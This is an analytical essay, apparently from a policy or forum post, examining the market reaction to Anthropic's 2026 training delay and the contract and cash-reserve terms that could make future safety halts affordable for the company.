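Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, so the rise added about $250 billion to its market value, as much as all the cash in the 90-day example.

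The episode counts against the idea that any halt will cause shareholders to panic, and a board considering a short training delay could reasonably cite it. But it doesn't show that investors will reward caution. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were already volatile. They had opened far above the $83 offer price and fallen almost back to it the next day. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions weekend rumors that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and some buyers may have cared more about those than about the delay.

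Some startups that build on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were worried when the two companies made their first pledges in September to slow the pace of development, according to Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. That was before the November delay. Worried customers may still have nowhere better to go, especially if every leading developer slows down together, but a startup that has planned its product around the next Claude model has good reason to keep a second supplier ready.

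### A cheap halt with a small effect

The delay seems to have cost Anthropic little money, but it may also have slowed AI development very little. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this figure slightly too low.

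The estimate is so small because Anthropic stopped only one part of its work. Its researchers could still run experiments, improve existing models and design the next run while they waited. Lifland expected a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to speed up its own research. If the company did this throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

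These figures depend heavily on a forecasting model that nobody can test yet. They also measure how long new capabilities were postponed, which wasn't Anthropic's main purpose. If the company used six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could have been worthwhile even if it postponed new capabilities by only a few days. Stolen weights can't be recovered, and the board can no longer withdraw a model once a thief has its weights.

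On a more skeptical reading, Anthropic gave up almost nothing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from building models to safety work. Nolan reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Reassigning them is a more convincing sacrifice than the date change, because they can't spend the same hours making models more capable.

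Six weeks of development also produces more progress than it used to. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, pausing all development for six weeks would lose as much progress as a three-month pause would have the year before. But a full pause would also stop the experiments and leave many more people and chips idle.

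A board should therefore be careful about treating the November delay as proof that the company can afford to stop. Anthropic delayed one training run for a few weeks, when management supported the delay and the company had a great deal of cash. Longer halts that cover more of the company's work would slow development more, but they could also threaten its ability to pay for computing after 2027.

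### Making the bills easier to pause

A right to suspend payments would deal with the bills most directly. A certified safety halt could let Anthropic stop paying its three big cloud suppliers for up to 90 days and add the missed payments to the end of the contracts. Sean calculates that the minimum payments average about $34 billion a year, so a 90-day suspension would defer roughly $8.4 billion, almost half of the commitments due in the 90-day example.

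If the suppliers received that money seven years late and could otherwise earn 8% a year on it, the delay would cost them about $3.5 billion. With a 5% chance of such a halt each year, they would want about $175 million a year for granting the right, or 0.5% of what Anthropic pays them. The right could cost less if the suppliers rented out the idle chips during the halt. A cautious company might consider this a low price for being able to stop.

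Smaller suppliers would find it harder to agree. Many borrow money to buy chips and build data centers, and their lenders rely on the customer's promise to pay. A lender will charge more, or refuse, if a safety committee can interrupt the payments. Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers could deliver late or not at all if financing became scarce. Google could probably wait 90 days for its money, but a young data center company with monthly loan payments might not survive the wait, and Anthropic would then lose the capacity permanently.

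The company could instead ask for the right to resell capacity it isn't using. Anthropic pays extra for short-term computing because demand is strong, so other firms would probably pay well for idle chips too. But many likely buyers are rival AI developers. A board could stop its own training run and then cover the bill by renting the chips to a less careful company that uses them to train a similar model. A resale clause should therefore limit what buyers may do with the chips, for example by allowing them to run existing models but not train large new ones. That limit would lower the resale price and be hard to check without the cloud supplier's help.

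A company with a cash reserve can pay its bills during a halt without asking suppliers for concessions. In the example, $23 billion would cover the full cost of withdrawing every model for 90 days. Anthropic has more than ten times that amount, but it plans to use the money from its share sale for general purposes, including computing, and no publicly known commitment requires it to set any aside for a halt. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. That leaves a financial cushion, but in a weak year Anthropic would need it for ordinary bills as well as for a halt.

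The reserve would be more dependable if an outside trustee held it and could release it only during a certified halt. Otherwise, management could spend it on chips in a good year and then truthfully say in a bad year that the company couldn't afford to halt. Shareholders would object to leaving $23 billion in safe, low-interest investments, though their objection is weaker if the company must keep a large cash balance anyway to reassure suppliers.

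The easiest term to write would adjust suppliers' funding targets for a halt. Google's targets look back over 12 months, so the contract could leave out the days of a certified halt and scale up the rest:

adjusted revenue = *R* × 365 / (365 − *h*)

Here *R* is actual revenue over the year and *h* is the number of days the halt lasted. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's annual revenue is about $67.3 billion. A 90-day withdrawal would reduce that to $50.7 billion, and the formula would adjust it back to $67.3 billion, so the halt alone would not cause the company to miss a target. Revenue lost because customers stayed away after sales resumed would still count against the company. Google might accept this adjustment because it would still be protected against a lasting decline. AMD could similarly give Anthropic extra time to deploy its chips.

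All these terms, like a bond that pays out during a halt, would tempt a struggling company to invent a safety problem. Suppliers would so insist that someone outside the company certify the halt, and they would probably limit how often the company could use the terms. These restrictions are reasonable, but a supplier that also sells competing models, as Google does, should not help choose the certifier.

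Anthropic has already signed its largest agreements, and its suppliers have little reason to reopen them without getting something in return. But Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need still more computing than it has ordered. If he is right, the company will soon be negotiating again, with ample cash and several suppliers that want its business, and could make suspension rights a condition of the new agreements.
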